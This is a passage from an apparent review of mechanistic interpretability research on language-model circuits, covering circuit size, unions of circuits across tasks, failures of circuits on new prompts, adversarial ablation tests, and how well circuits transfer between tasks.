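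Setting many of a model's weights to zero does not guarantee smaller circuits. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) compares a vision transformer with four versions that had weights removed after training. At equal fidelity, the pruned models' circuits were larger than the original's by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points of all nodes. The difference depended partly on the ablation method, and the pruned models were much less sparse than Gao and colleagues' sparsest. Still, the result suggests that smaller circuits come more from a model learning to work with few connections, or from finding a sparse way to rewrite its weights, than from the number of zeros.

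### What a second task adds

Suppose someone has found a circuit for each of two tasks and wants one that covers both. The obvious candidate is the union, which contains every part that is in at least one of them. If both circuits have n parts and share s of them, the union has 2n − s parts. Their overlap is J = s / (2n − s), the Jaccard index, and rearranging gives

size of the union = 2n / (1 + J)

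Li and Subramani found an average overlap of 0.56 between tasks for one kind of circuit made of whole components. At that overlap, two circuits of 100 parts contain 128 distinct parts in total, so the second task adds 28. They found almost no overlap for most pairs of neuron-level circuits. If the overlap were 0.05, for example, the total would be 190 and the second task would add 90.

With more than two tasks, the overlap between pairs no longer determines the size of the union. Suppose three circuits have 100 parts each and every pair has an overlap of 0.56, or about 72 shared parts. If all three share the same 72, the union has 156 parts. If every part of the third circuit is already in at least one of the first two, the union has only 128. The table assumes that all the circuits share one core and have no other parts in common.

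| Number of tasks | Size of the union at J = 0.56 | Size of the union at J = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 128 | 190 |
| 3 | 156 | 281 |
| 6 | 241 | 552 |
| 10 | 354 | 914 |

Li and Subramani found some sharing of this kind in one Llama model, where 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six of their tasks. But even with a large shared core, covering more tasks takes a larger circuit. If each task's circuit took up a tenth of the model, the union of ten would take up 35% of it at the higher overlap and 91% at the lower one. A circuit that takes up 91% of the model leaves out so little that it is hardly an explanation.

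The broad circuits that researchers have found tend to be large. Mondorf and colleagues studied a small transformer that performs ten operations on strings of symbols, such as reversing them. Its largest circuit, for placing a second string before the first, kept 39% of the neuron activations and did well on all the operations that involve two strings. A large circuit for hypernymy (naming the category a thing belongs to) also works on many other tasks.

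### Why a union can be too large or fail to work

The formula gives the size of the union, which may differ from the size of the smallest circuit that can do both tasks. In the invented four-part model from earlier, the smallest circuit for names is {1, 2} and the smallest for colours is {4}. Their union has three parts, but {1, 2} can do both tasks without part 4. Searching on colours alone misses this because it doesn't take into account which parts names already use.

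Real models can have many such alternatives. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found one IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, then searched for another, adding a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and both predicted the right name every time, yet they shared only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Their union has 2,351 edges, about twice as many as either circuit alone. If circuits for a single task can differ this much, a low overlap between the circuits for two tasks may partly reflect which alternatives the searches happened to find.

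A joint search avoids some of this waste. It minimises the losses of both tasks plus λ times the number of parts, so a part that both tasks use counts only once. Separate searches count that part twice, so they don't favour shared parts. Reversing the penalty used by Chen, Jin and colleagues to reward reuse would have a similar effect.

The union may also fail at one of the tasks, even if each circuit does its own task well. The union restores parts that were ablated when each circuit ran alone, and these can change the result. Mondorf and colleagues' circuit for reversing a string was correct 96% of the time, but when they combined it with the circuit for swapping the first and last symbols, accuracy on reversing fell to 45%. Part of this drop may come from the baseline, because the parts outside the union received average activations from only one of the two tasks. A union can also gain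 an ability that both circuits lack. Neither the circuit for repeating a string nor the one for reversing it could echo the last symbol, but their union did so 78% of the time.

The same problem appears in HuBERT, a speech model. In *CircuitTree*, Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) extracted 39 circuits from it, each detecting one vowel or consonant. For pairs of vowels, simple unions of the circuits did substantially worse than running them separately. Some circuits kept 2% to 3% of the weights and others 15% to 20%, and the union of a sparse circuit with a dense one behaved like the dense one. Even when two circuits were equally dense, a weight that helped to recognise one sound could make another harder to recognise.

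To fix this, they rescaled the weights and merged the circuits one matrix at a time, accepting a merger only if it barely reduced accuracy on each sound. The merged system identified 64.8% of syllables, compared with 66.0% for the separate circuits. Of the matrices, 99.5% were shared by at least some of the sounds, but only 30.3% by all of them. This shows that many circuits can share most of their components with little loss of accuracy. But the merged system is no longer a plain union of the circuits, since rescaling changes the weights and some sounds keep their own versions of a matrix.

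If the smallest circuit for each of two tasks has 100 parts, a circuit that does both must have at least 100, because it has to do each of them. It may need fewer parts than the union of the two circuits, or more if the union doesn't work without additional parts.

### Parts, fineness and effort

"Complexity" has so far meant the number of parts in a circuit, but this number depends on how finely the researcher divides the model. In Li and Subramani's models, a circuit with a tenth of the nodes would have 23 to 119 parts if the parts are components, and about 23,000 to 35,000 if they are neurons.

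How the model is divided into parts also affects how many parts must be added to cover a second task. The overlaps of 0.56 and 0.05 describe circuits made of different kinds of parts, so the unions of 128 and 190 do not show that coarse circuits need less extra machinery for a second task. Two tasks may use entirely different neurons in the same MLP block. At the coarse level they share that block, so the second task appears to add nothing even though it uses additional neurons.

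Even at a fixed level of detail, the count depends on what the researcher includes. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) examined a transformer that predicts the next step of a proof. A circuit in this model can include only the parts needed to preserve the prediction, or also the surrounding parts that carry information to and from them. This choice changed how much the circuits' edges overlapped, and at times the overlap was no better than chance, though the set of selected attention heads remained stable. Measured size can also depend on whether units or connections are counted. Yan and colleagues point out that a method may keep very few units, each connected to almost everything, so they report both numbers.

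Neither count directly determines how much human effort a circuit requires. Gao and colleagues spent about a day of a researcher's work on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. That included removing unnecessary nodes by hand and testing their description of what each node does. They call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability", and a circuit that a search has pruned very hard may not even be faithful to the model. The extra work can yield predictions about the full model's behavior. Because the bracket circuit averages over the preceding text, they predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model treat a nested list as if it were not nested. The full model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

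*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that software now does much of the work of finding circuits, but explaining them still depends largely on people. This makes the added work of explanation an important drawback of breadth. A researcher needs to explain a part only once if two tasks use it in the same way, but has to explain both uses if they differ, even though it still counts as one part in the union. For the string-closing circuit, a researcher has to cover 9 edges to explain one task, but would have to cover 41 to explain everything its four main parts do.

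## Whether a circuit holds across its own task

A narrow circuit can be a good explanation even if it fails on unrelated tasks, but it should work on new examples of its own task. Researchers extract a circuit from a sample of prompts and then use it to describe how the model does the task in general. The model uses the same weights on new prompts as on the sample. If the circuit fails on new prompts where the model succeeds, the search has fitted the circuit to the sample, and the description does not match what the model does.

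### Failures that an average hides

Most faithfulness scores are averages, so a circuit can score well and still fail badly on some prompts. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the inputs on which three published circuits (for IOI, year ranges and Python documentation) did worst. For each circuit, they paired each of 1,000 ordinary prompts with each of 1,000 altered ones and compared the circuit's output with the full model's on all million pairs. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

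The IOI circuit's divergence averaged 5.15 and reached a maximum of 14.64 on the prompt "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The full model's top choice there was "Tiffany", and the circuit's was "them". Six of the ten worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic. But gender may matter just as much, because in all ten cases the right answer is a woman's name and the altered sentence contains only names usually given to men.

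This test was harsher than the original one because the altered sentences could have a different object and place, whereas the original ones changed only the names. With the original pairing, the average IOI divergence fell to 0.59, but the worst case was still more than 15 standard deviations above the average. In the worst cases, the circuit gave a high probability to the giver's name or to a name from the altered sentence. The year-range circuit did much better, and its top answer matched the full model's in all ten of its worst cases under the harsher test.

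An automated search can cause such failures by dropping parts that matter only on rare prompts. Testing on more prompts helps up to a point. According to uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, about 1,050 random prompts are enough to put an upper bound on the divergence for 99% of prompts, with 95% confidence, but the bound doesn't cover the remaining 1%, where such failures would be.

### What a search for small circuits can find

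*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives stronger evidence that searches can go wrong. It repeats Gao and colleagues' work on transformers trained with few nonzero weights, using two-layer models trained on simple stories. The main result mostly held up. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits than a dense model at the same loss, and the circuits looked interpretable. But four further checks suggested that the circuits misrepresented the models they came from.

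The first check used a nonsense task. In the ordinary task, the model has to follow "when rita went to the woods," with "she", or with "he" if the name is a man's. The author changed the targets to "when" for women and "is" for men, which make no sense in the story. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The ordinary task needed only about 10 nodes, so the real behaviour was easier to reproduce, but 30 is still very few.

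A search can do this because choosing which nodes to keep is a kind of training. The search adjusts thousands of switches to reduce a loss, and with enough nodes to choose from, it can assemble a behaviour that the model does not have. The post cites earlier work that got good performance on vision tasks from networks with random weights just by switching parts off. Comparing the circuit's output with the full model's, instead of with a target word, would catch the nonsense circuit, but not every circuit of this sort.

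Another check compared attention patterns in the full model and the circuit. In the full model, the head that the pronoun circuit uses attends strongly from the last token to the name. The circuit contains none of the head's query or key nodes, so there the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because its value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. It therefore leaves out how the model finds the name, which is an important part of what the model does.

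Some nodes also changed roles. One node activated negatively on women's names in the circuit but positively on men's names in the full model. Another separated questions from statements in the circuit, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence did not predict whether the sentence was a question. Labels based on how these nodes behave in the circuit would therefore be wrong for the full model.

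The last check, the one most relevant to fresh examples, used a simplified IOI task with prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first name. Every prompt in the search paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could get the right answer by outputting either the pronoun that matches the first name or the one that does not match the second. These two rules disagree only when both people have the same gender. After "when leo went to the shop, alex urged", the first rule gives "him" and the second gives "her".

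The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.89 on the mixed-gender prompts and 0.81 on same-gender ones, counting only "him" and "her". Of 100 runs of the search from different random starting points, 77 met the loss target. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near 0 on same-gender prompts. A circuit that had no information about the names would give about 0.5, so these circuits were consistently following the wrong rule. Other runs with the same settings found circuits that behaved quite differently on those prompts.

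The wrong rule misdescribes how the model handles even mixed-gender prompts, so the failed circuits can't be defended as explanations of those prompts alone. If the model relied mainly on the second name, it would get same-gender prompts wrong, but it usually gets them right. The model may use both rules to some extent, but a circuit with only the wrong rule leaves out the more important one. Comparing the circuit's outputs with the full model's during the search would not fix this, because the two rules give the same answer on every prompt the search used.

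### How normalisation helps a pruned model cheat

Part of the problem comes from the final layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size just before the model computes its logits. Removing nodes makes the stream smaller, so this division amplifies what is left.

Suppose 40 nodes each add 0.1 in the direction that favours the right word, for a total of 4, and the whole stream has a size of 10. After normalisation, the signal for the right word is 4 / 10 = 0.4. A circuit that keeps only 10 of these nodes adds 1 in that direction. If pruning has also shrunk the stream to a size of 2, the normalised signal is 1 / 2 = 0.5, so the circuit favours the right word more strongly than the full model does, even though its nodes add only a quarter as much in that direction.

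To prevent this, the author ran the full model on each batch of text, saved the amounts its normalisation divided by, and used the same amounts in the pruned model. Circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss, which suggests that normalisation had been helping the small ones. On same-gender prompts, freezing the normalisation this way made circuits generalise better in a larger model but worse in a smaller one. The author had tuned the search settings once for each model and reused them for all 100 runs, so one lucky or unlucky choice may explain the difference.

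The choice of baseline may also have contributed. The author used zeros because they usually gave much smaller circuits than averages did, but later thought that averages might have been more faithful, even though the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name would then have needed about 100 nodes. A commenter on the post had generally found that averages gave smaller circuits. The four checks show what this search can do in small models, but not how often the same problem occurs in Gao and colleagues' own circuits. Still, neither a low loss nor a readable diagram would have revealed the problem.

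### Letting an adversary choose the ablations

The standard test switches off everything outside the circuit at once. Another commenter, who works on breaking models' weights into simpler pieces, argued that this makes it too easy to find a small circuit. A large model contains many groups of parts whose effects cancel. Suppose one part outside the circuit raises the logit of the right answer by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so the circuit appears to need neither, although removing only the first would make the model go wrong.

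The commenter proposes ablating only some of the parts outside the circuit, chosen at random or by an adversary. The adversary is an optimiser that searches for the subset whose ablation raises the loss the most. In the example, it would ablate the helpful part and leave the harmful one on. The commenter adds that this makes it unnecessary to freeze the normalisation, presumably because the adversary can leave on parts that keep the stream large.

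The adversary also needs limits. If it could pick a different combination for each prompt, it could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise, so the commenter's team makes it pick one combination for a whole batch of prompts.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a definition. A set of parts is mechanistically faithful if it and every larger set that contains it are enough to produce the model's output. With n parts outside the circuit, there are 2ⁿ such sets, and the standard test checks only the circuit alone. The definition complements Wang and colleagues' completeness test, which removes groups of parts from inside the circuit. Nobody can check every set in a large model, so Bushnaq and colleagues train against ablations chosen to do damage.

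*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* applies the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, splitting its weight matrices into simple pieces that add up to the originals. The paper's announcement reports that the adversary was important for finding which pieces mattered, and that this casts some doubt on the subnetworks found by most other methods. The researchers have a competing method to promote, and their pieces are not heads or neurons, so the size of the problem in published circuits remains uncertain. But their definition rules out explanations that work only because the rest of the model is inactive.

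### Different edges with the same function

Circuits with different edges can work equally well on fresh prompts, as in Makou and colleagues' copying task. Each prompt has five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five words again, and the model must produce the target. The altered prompt replaces the repeated five words with random ones, which removes the cue for copying. Makou and colleagues divided the vocabulary into four bands by how common each word was in the training data, and added a control condition that drew from all four. They ran three searches for each of the five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which gave the 75 circuits.

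Circuits passed the basic test of working on fresh examples from the same band. When Makou and colleagues ran a circuit on test prompts from another sample of that band, its average accuracy was 99.0% to 101.7% of its accuracy on its own sample, depending on the model. But the circuits' edges varied a great deal, even within a band.

| Pythia model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Benefit that carries over to other bands |
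|---|---|---|---|
| 70M parameters | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 93% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% |

The last column shows the results of a test of whether the edges that differ between bands have band-specific effects. Makou and colleagues started with the core of edges found under all five conditions, added other edges from one band's circuit, and measured the gain in accuracy. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 76 percentage points on the band the edges came from and by 73 points on the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 1 point.

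How much accuracy the core recovers depends on how many conditions an edge must appear under to be included. In the largest model, edges found under all five conditions recovered only about 14% of the circuits' accuracy. The core mentioned earlier, which recovered at least 99%, contains every edge found under at least three of the five. One would expect this gap if the model has several interchangeable connections for the same step and each search keeps a different selection of them. Requiring an edge to appear every time would then discard the step altogether.

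However, individual circuits are not perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words were 92% accurate on more common words, while circuits found with more common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to circuit size, because the rare-word circuits are larger and contain most of the edges in the others. Results from a second task, choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a noun, support their explanation. On that task, the rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, and the difference reversed in four of the five models.

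All these results depend on keeping only the edges the search selected. Many studies instead keep every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. In the largest Pythia model, each component has about 200 outgoing edges on average. If a circuit includes three of a component's 200 edges, this lenient method restores the other 197 and counts their effect as part of the circuit's performance. For the core common to all five conditions, this raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. The method can therefore make an incomplete circuit look nearly perfect, and it can turn two circuits with different edges into almost the same graph before they are compared.

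To check that their tests could detect separate mechanisms, Makou and colleagues used the ten small two-rule transformers mentioned earlier. A token at the start of the prompt indicated whether the model should copy a word from earlier in the prompt or ignore the rest of the prompt and use a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, removing attention heads from the later layers impaired copying but not the memorised answers, and removing MLP blocks did the reverse.

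In those six models, circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.789, compared with 0.211 for different rules. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The control is weaker evidence about mechanisms that share most of their parts, or that use the same edge at different positions in the text, because the search made one decision per edge for all positions.

### Tasks that the model may not treat as one

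A circuit can also fail on part of its task because the model switches to another method there. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) found signs that Gemma-2-2B uses more than one method to add two numbers, though this looks like one task to a person. Sun divided addition into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each number, from one to eight. For each subtask, Sun scored every edge by how much ablating it alone changed performance, then compared the edge rankings across subtasks.

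At a correlation threshold of 0.6, the subtasks fell into about five groups. One group contained sums of numbers with equal lengths, and others contained sums where the first or the second number was longer. The groups matched differences in accuracy. For some pairs of lengths, accuracy changed by more than 20 percentage points when the longer number moved from first to second place, although the order doesn't affect the sum.

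A circuit extracted from sums with a longer first number might therefore fail on the reverse order because the model has not learned a single method for both, and that failure would be a correct finding about the model. But at a threshold of 0.4 all 64 subtasks form one group, so the number of methods depends partly on the threshold chosen. Makou and colleagues' results also show that circuits with different edges can use the same method. Settling the question would require running each group's circuit on the other groups' sums. A circuit that fails on the same sums as the full model is representing the model accurately, whereas the pronoun circuits failed where the full model succeeded.

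### Nearly disjoint circuits for one task

The two IOI circuits described earlier, which overlap by 4.1%, come from *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. In that paper, Chen and colleagues make the more radical argument that a task has several largely separate mechanisms, rather than one, active in the model at the same time.

Chen and colleagues repeated the search 20 times with a penalty for reusing edges. The circuits had 929 edges on average and chose the right name 99.6% of the time, but only 11 edges appeared in all of them. The penalty was not the main cause of this small overlap, since 20 searches that differed only in their random starting points shared just 20 edges. Other search methods were unstable too. One returned different circuits when the researchers changed the order in which it considered the heads in a layer, and another did so when they changed the names in the sentences.

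The two circuits share 96 of GPT-2 small's edges, about twice the 46 or so that two random sets of the same sizes would share, though Chen and colleagues describe this 4.1% overlap as close to chance. Twenty random sets would almost certainly have no edge in common, so the 11 edges shared by all twenty circuits are meaningful. With everything except those 11 edges set to zero, the model still produces the right name more than 90% of the time.

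Chen and colleagues then reduced these 11 edges to three that still reach 86.7%. They lead from the input to the first MLP block, from there to the values of one late attention head, and from that head to the output. Wang and colleagues had identified this head as one of the two negative name movers, which make the names they attend to less likely. Without input to its queries and keys, the head should attend equally to every position. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head would lower "John" about twice as much and leave "Mary" ahead. If this is right, the three edges solve the task by counting names, without the inhibition of other heads that Wang and colleagues described. This three-edge circuit resembles the pronoun circuit that no longer had to find the name.

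A search on both orders of the names together found no circuit that exceeded 80% accuracy without these three edges. When Chen and colleagues searched on each order separately, they again found accurate circuits that used none of the three. Treating both orders as one task therefore affects which parts appear indispensable.

They offer a theoretical explanation for why so many circuits pass. If each edge adds roughly its own amount to the output, the difference between a circuit's logits for two names is a sum of many small contributions. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with the number of edges that many different sets of edges must have nearly the same sum. Choosing the right name requires only that its logit be larger than the other's, so small differences between the sums don't matter.

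Fewer circuits can meet a stricter target. With one search method, circuits that only had to choose the right name overlapped by as little as 0.064, but the lowest overlap was 0.340 when they had to match the model's probabilities for every word in the vocabulary. Chen and colleagues think the stricter target keeps edges that serve the general output more than the task. That target probably also excludes circuits that reach the right name by a route the model does not use.

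### What "the circuit" can mean

The theoretical argument proves that many subgraphs can give the same answers, but not that the model uses each of them. The commenter on the LessWrong post starts from much the same fact, that contributions can add up or cancel in many ways, and concludes that a researcher can find almost any result they want by searching.

Chen and colleagues' deletion results count against the idea that their two IOI circuits are independent mechanisms. Deleting the first circuit leaves about 93% of the second circuit's edges in place, along with the rest of the model. If the second circuit were independent, the model should still choose the right name most of the time. Instead, its accuracy fell to 46%, about the level of guessing. The 96 shared edges may include some that both circuits need, or the second circuit may work only when the rest of the model is turned off.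 Either way, finding two circuits that each work in isolation is not enough to show that a model has two separate ways of doing a task.

Makou and colleagues distinguish three reasons why searches may disagree: the search may be unstable, several subgraphs may pass the same test, or the model may really have several routes. Their results directly support the first two and are compatible with the third.

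Agreement between circuits can also be misleading. In the proof-writing model discussed earlier, dense and sparse versions appeared to share many attention heads. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* reports that this overlap fell sharply when ties between equally scored heads were broken at random instead of by a fixed rule.

The phrase "the IOI circuit" can therefore name a particular published subgraph, but it does not mean that GPT-2 small has only one subgraph that can do the task. A claim that an edge is part of the model's mechanism needs more support. Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches, keeping the edges that most of them select, and testing exactly those edges under other conditions. The pronoun experiment shows that the tests also need prompts for which rival rules predict different answers. A description of the mechanism,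 such as "the model copies the word that followed last time", can pass all these tests even if no single list of edges does.

Repeated searches also give a baseline for comparing tasks. In the largest Pythia model, two searches on the same band had an average overlap of only 0.385, so an overlap that low between two different tasks would be no evidence that the model uses different mechanisms for them.

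## Running one task's circuit on another task

Overlap does not reliably show whether two tasks use the same mechanism, so researchers also run one task's circuit on the other task's prompts and measure how well it performs. A high score can come from a shared mechanism, but it can also have other causes.

### How the test works

To test whether a circuit for task A can also do task B, a researcher gives the model an ordinary prompt from task B and leaves the circuit's edges running. Every other edge receives the activation it has on an altered prompt, also from task B. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) emphasise in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* that task A contributes only the list of edges and none of the activations.

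The usual faithfulness formula then applies, with everything measured on task B. Many studies also divide the result by the score of task B's own circuit, because even that circuit rarely reproduces the model's behaviour completely:

transfer from A to B = faithfulness of circuit A on task B / faithfulness of circuit B on task B

Suppose the intact model's logit for the right answer to task B is 5 higher than its logit for the wrong answer on ordinary prompts, and 1 lower on altered ones. With only circuit A running, the right answer's logit is 2 higher. Circuit A's faithfulness on task B is then (2 + 1) / (5 + 1) = 0.5. If task B's own circuit has a faithfulness of 0.85, the transfer score is 0.5 / 0.85 = 0.59.

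Taking the baseline from task B makes the test easier, because the rest of the model still supplies the information that task B's two prompts share. For example, if the IOI circuit runs on the year-range task and the altered prompt has 1701 instead of 1741, the circuit only has to convey the difference between those two years.

Mondorf and colleagues instead replace activations outside the circuit with their averages on the circuit's own task. When they run their circuit for copying a string on a prompt that asks for a swap, the rest of the model is therefore set to its average values for copying. Those averages may carry traces of the instruction to copy, which would push the output towards copying. A low score could then come from the averages as well as from the circuit lacking parts that the swap needs.

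With either baseline, running circuit A on task B can give a different result from running circuit B on task A, because each test shows only whether the circuit being run contains what the other task needs. In Mondorf and colleagues' model, the circuit for repeating a string copies strings correctly 90% of the time, but the copying circuit performs poorly at repeating, even though repeating a string only means copying it twice. The copying circuit is the smallest of the ten, and most of it lies inside the others.

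### Most pairs of tasks show little transfer

Hanna and colleagues started with six tasks in GPT-2 small: IOI, year ranges, verb agreement, choosing "he" or "she" for a profession, naming the country a capital belongs to, and naming the category of a thing ("diamonds, and other" should lead to "gems"). For each task, they used the smallest circuit they had found with a faithfulness of at least 85%.

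They wanted to know whether overlap predicts transfer, and to test this they needed some circuits that did transfer, so they added three close relatives of the original tasks. Two were variants of the year-range task, one about a range of prices and one about an increasing sequence of numbers. In the third, the model had to name a country's capital instead of a capital's country. Circuits transferred well among the year-range variants and between the two tasks about capitals. Most other pairs scored close to zero.

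In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) later found much the same in five larger models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They used a distinction from neuroscience between formal abilities, which produce correct words and grammar, and functional abilities, which use language for something else, such as reasoning or recalling facts. Some neuroscientists hold that the human brain handles the two in different regions. The formal tasks included verb agreement and forming the plural of an invented word, while the functional tasks included IOI, year ranges and naming capitals.

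The median score was 0.11 when a circuit for one formal task ran on another, and 0.14 between two functional tasks. Between a formal and a functional task, it was 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. So circuits transferred better within each group, but a typical circuit still recovered very little of a related task. The grouping was clearer when Hanna and colleagues compared tasks by how well each of the circuits performed on them. All five formal tasks then formed one cluster, separate from the functional ones. The separation was clearer still for circuits made of whole components or of neurons.

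Kisako and colleagues looked more closely at one functional ability, arithmetic. They used ten tasks and five models, and each circuit contained the 2.5% of edges with the highest estimated effect on its task. The table gives some of their scores for Qwen3-8B, not yet divided by the score of the task's own circuit. In "sums in digits", the model completes prompts such as "The answer to 2 * 1 + 3 = is". In "sums in words", the prompt uses "two times one plus three" and the correct answer is a word. In "spelling out", the model turns a sum in digits into words without calculating it.

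| Circuit from | Sums in digits | Sums in words | Spelling out | Verb agreement | Choosing "he" or "she" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Sums in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| Spelling out | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 1.13 | 0.48 |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 1.01 |

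Kisako and colleagues conclude that the circuits for arithmetic and for language are largely separate. The arithmetic circuits are indeed useless for grammar, but the verb-agreement circuit scores 0.24 on sums, 40% of the arithmetic circuit's own score. In Gemma-2-2B, the verb-agreement circuit scores only 0.02 on sums, compared with 0.41 for the arithmetic circuit, so the transfer from grammar to sums isn't a general property of language models.

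Every circuit in the table has the same number of edges, so size can't explain why transfer runs in only one direction. General machinery that many tasks use may explain it. The 2025 study by Hanna and colleagues found that every circuit included every MLP block, and that nearly all the edges common to all tasks ran from one MLP block to another. A chain of MLP blocks might carry part of the difference between two sums but not the information a verb needs from an earlier noun. Testing random circuits of the same size would show how much an arbitrary 2.5% of the edges can recover.

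Even so, near-zero transfer does not count against a circuit as an explanation of its own task, since the search does not select for edges that only the second task needs. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that, in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, circuits found on prompts from either of two tasks alone were not faithful to both, while a circuit found on an equal mixture of the two was. All the circuits contained 5% of the model's edges, so the single-task circuits were large enough for both tasks but did not contain the right edges.

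### Why moderate overlap predicts little

Across the nine tasks in GPT-2 small, transfer correlated strongly with overlap, at 0.86 for nodes and 0.83 for edges. A straight line fitted to node overlap accounted for 74% of the variation in transfer. But these results are little help with partly overlapping circuits, where a prediction would be most useful, because it is already easy to guess that circuits with almost nothing in common won't transfer and that identical circuits will.

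The circuits for categories and for capital-to-country had a node overlap (Jaccard index) of 0.58. The category circuit scored 0.61 on capital-to-country, but the capital-to-country circuit scored only 0.2 on categories. The circuits for two of the year-range variants had a similar overlap, 0.64, and transferred well in both directions. The Jaccard index is the same in both directions, so it cannot predict that one circuit in a pair will transfer better than the other.

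Part of the problem is that the index gives similar scores to two different situations. If one circuit has 100 nodes and another has 58, all of which are also in the first, their overlap is 0.58. Two circuits of 100 nodes each that share 73 of them have an overlap of about 0.57, but each lacks 27 of the other's nodes. Hanna and colleagues tried measuring the share of one circuit's nodes or edges that the other contains, which depends on the direction of the comparison. This measure correctly showed that the category circuit covers much of the others, but it also made some pairs look too similar, such as categories and year ranges.

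Another difficulty is that some parts of a circuit matter much more than others. A circuit can contain almost all the right nodes and still fail because one connection is missing. Among the IOI circuits that a fast search method found, the smallest with at least 90% of the published circuit's nodes had a faithfulness of 0%, while the equivalent circuit for year ranges reached 51%. On verb agreement, the same method produced an unfaithful circuit that overlapped heavily with a faithful one. It probably failed because it lacked the edge from the input to the first MLP block.

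The string-editing model also has pairs of circuits that overlap more than most but transfer less well than many of the others. The circuits for reversing a string, swapping its ends and moving its first symbol to the end had pairwise overlaps of 0.36 to 0.42, compared with 0.20 to 0.30 for most pairs. These three circuits may share the parts that read the string and differ in the few parts that determine where each symbol goes.

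Weighting each shared edge by its effect would be an improvement, but according to the 2025 study, the fast methods for estimating these effects rank edges roughly correctly and estimate the effects' sizes poorly. Transfer tests avoid this problem because more important edges automatically affect the score more.

### Larger circuits transfer to more tasks

The category circuit in GPT-2 small scored 0.61 on capitals, probably in part because it was much larger than the others. A circuit with more edges is more likely to include those that another task needs. The category circuit also had moderate scores on verb agreement and on choosing a pronoun for a profession, which have little to do with categories. But naming a category and naming a country both require the model to retrieve a property of a word, so the two tasks may also share a mechanism.

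Shrinking the circuit can help separate these explanations. Kisako and colleagues' spelling-out circuit for Qwen3-8B scored 0.48 on sums in digits, which is 80% of the arithmetic circuit's own score. They suspected that spelling out required fewer than 2.5% of the edges. When they used the smallest circuit for each task with a faithfulness above 0.85, the spelling circuits transferred less to other tasks. Some of the earlier transfer therefore seems to have come from edges that the spelling task did not need.

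A large circuit does not necessarily work on other tasks. In the 2025 study, the large circuits for categories and coloured objects did comparatively well on other tasks, but the circuit for tracking which object is in which box, which was also large, did not do well.

Taking the union of two circuits deliberately creates a larger one, and some of Mondorf and colleagues' unions did much better on a third task than either circuit alone. The circuit for swapping the ends of a string reversed strings correctly 27% of the time, the repeating circuit 12%, and their union 56%. The union also moved the first symbol to the end in 31% of cases, compared with 7% and 1% for the separate circuits.

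The full model already reverses strings correctly 99% of the time, so adding parts back may restore some of that ability, whatever the parts did in their original circuits. This result therefore doesn't necessarily show that swapping and repeating are building blocks of reversal. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that the union moves the model's activations towards those of another task it has learned. Comparing the union with random additions of the same size would help show whether the particular combination matters.

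### Tasks can share most of an answer

Two tasks may often have the same right answer, so a circuit can score well on the second while still performing the first. The clearest case is the copying circuit in Mondorf and colleagues' model. They scored, from 0 to 1, how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's, averaged over all the tokens in the answer. The copying circuit scored 0.64 on the task of swapping a string's first and last symbols, which leaves the symbols in between unchanged.

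A circuit that only copies its input can get much of the swapping task right. For the string B Z V I W, the right answer is W Z V I B, so a perfect copier would get the middle three symbols right. If the marker for the end of the answer also counts, it would be right at four positions out of six, or 67%. When Mondorf and colleagues scored only the tokens where the two tasks' answers differ, the copying circuit's score fell from 0.64 to 0.01.

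The average therefore made an almost complete failure look like transfer. Longer strings would make the average more misleading, since a perfect copier would get an even larger share of the symbols right. A transfer test should score only the positions where the two tasks require different outputs, or at least report them separately. Counting an answer as correct only if every symbol is right also helps, because the circuit then gets no credit for the middle symbols alone.

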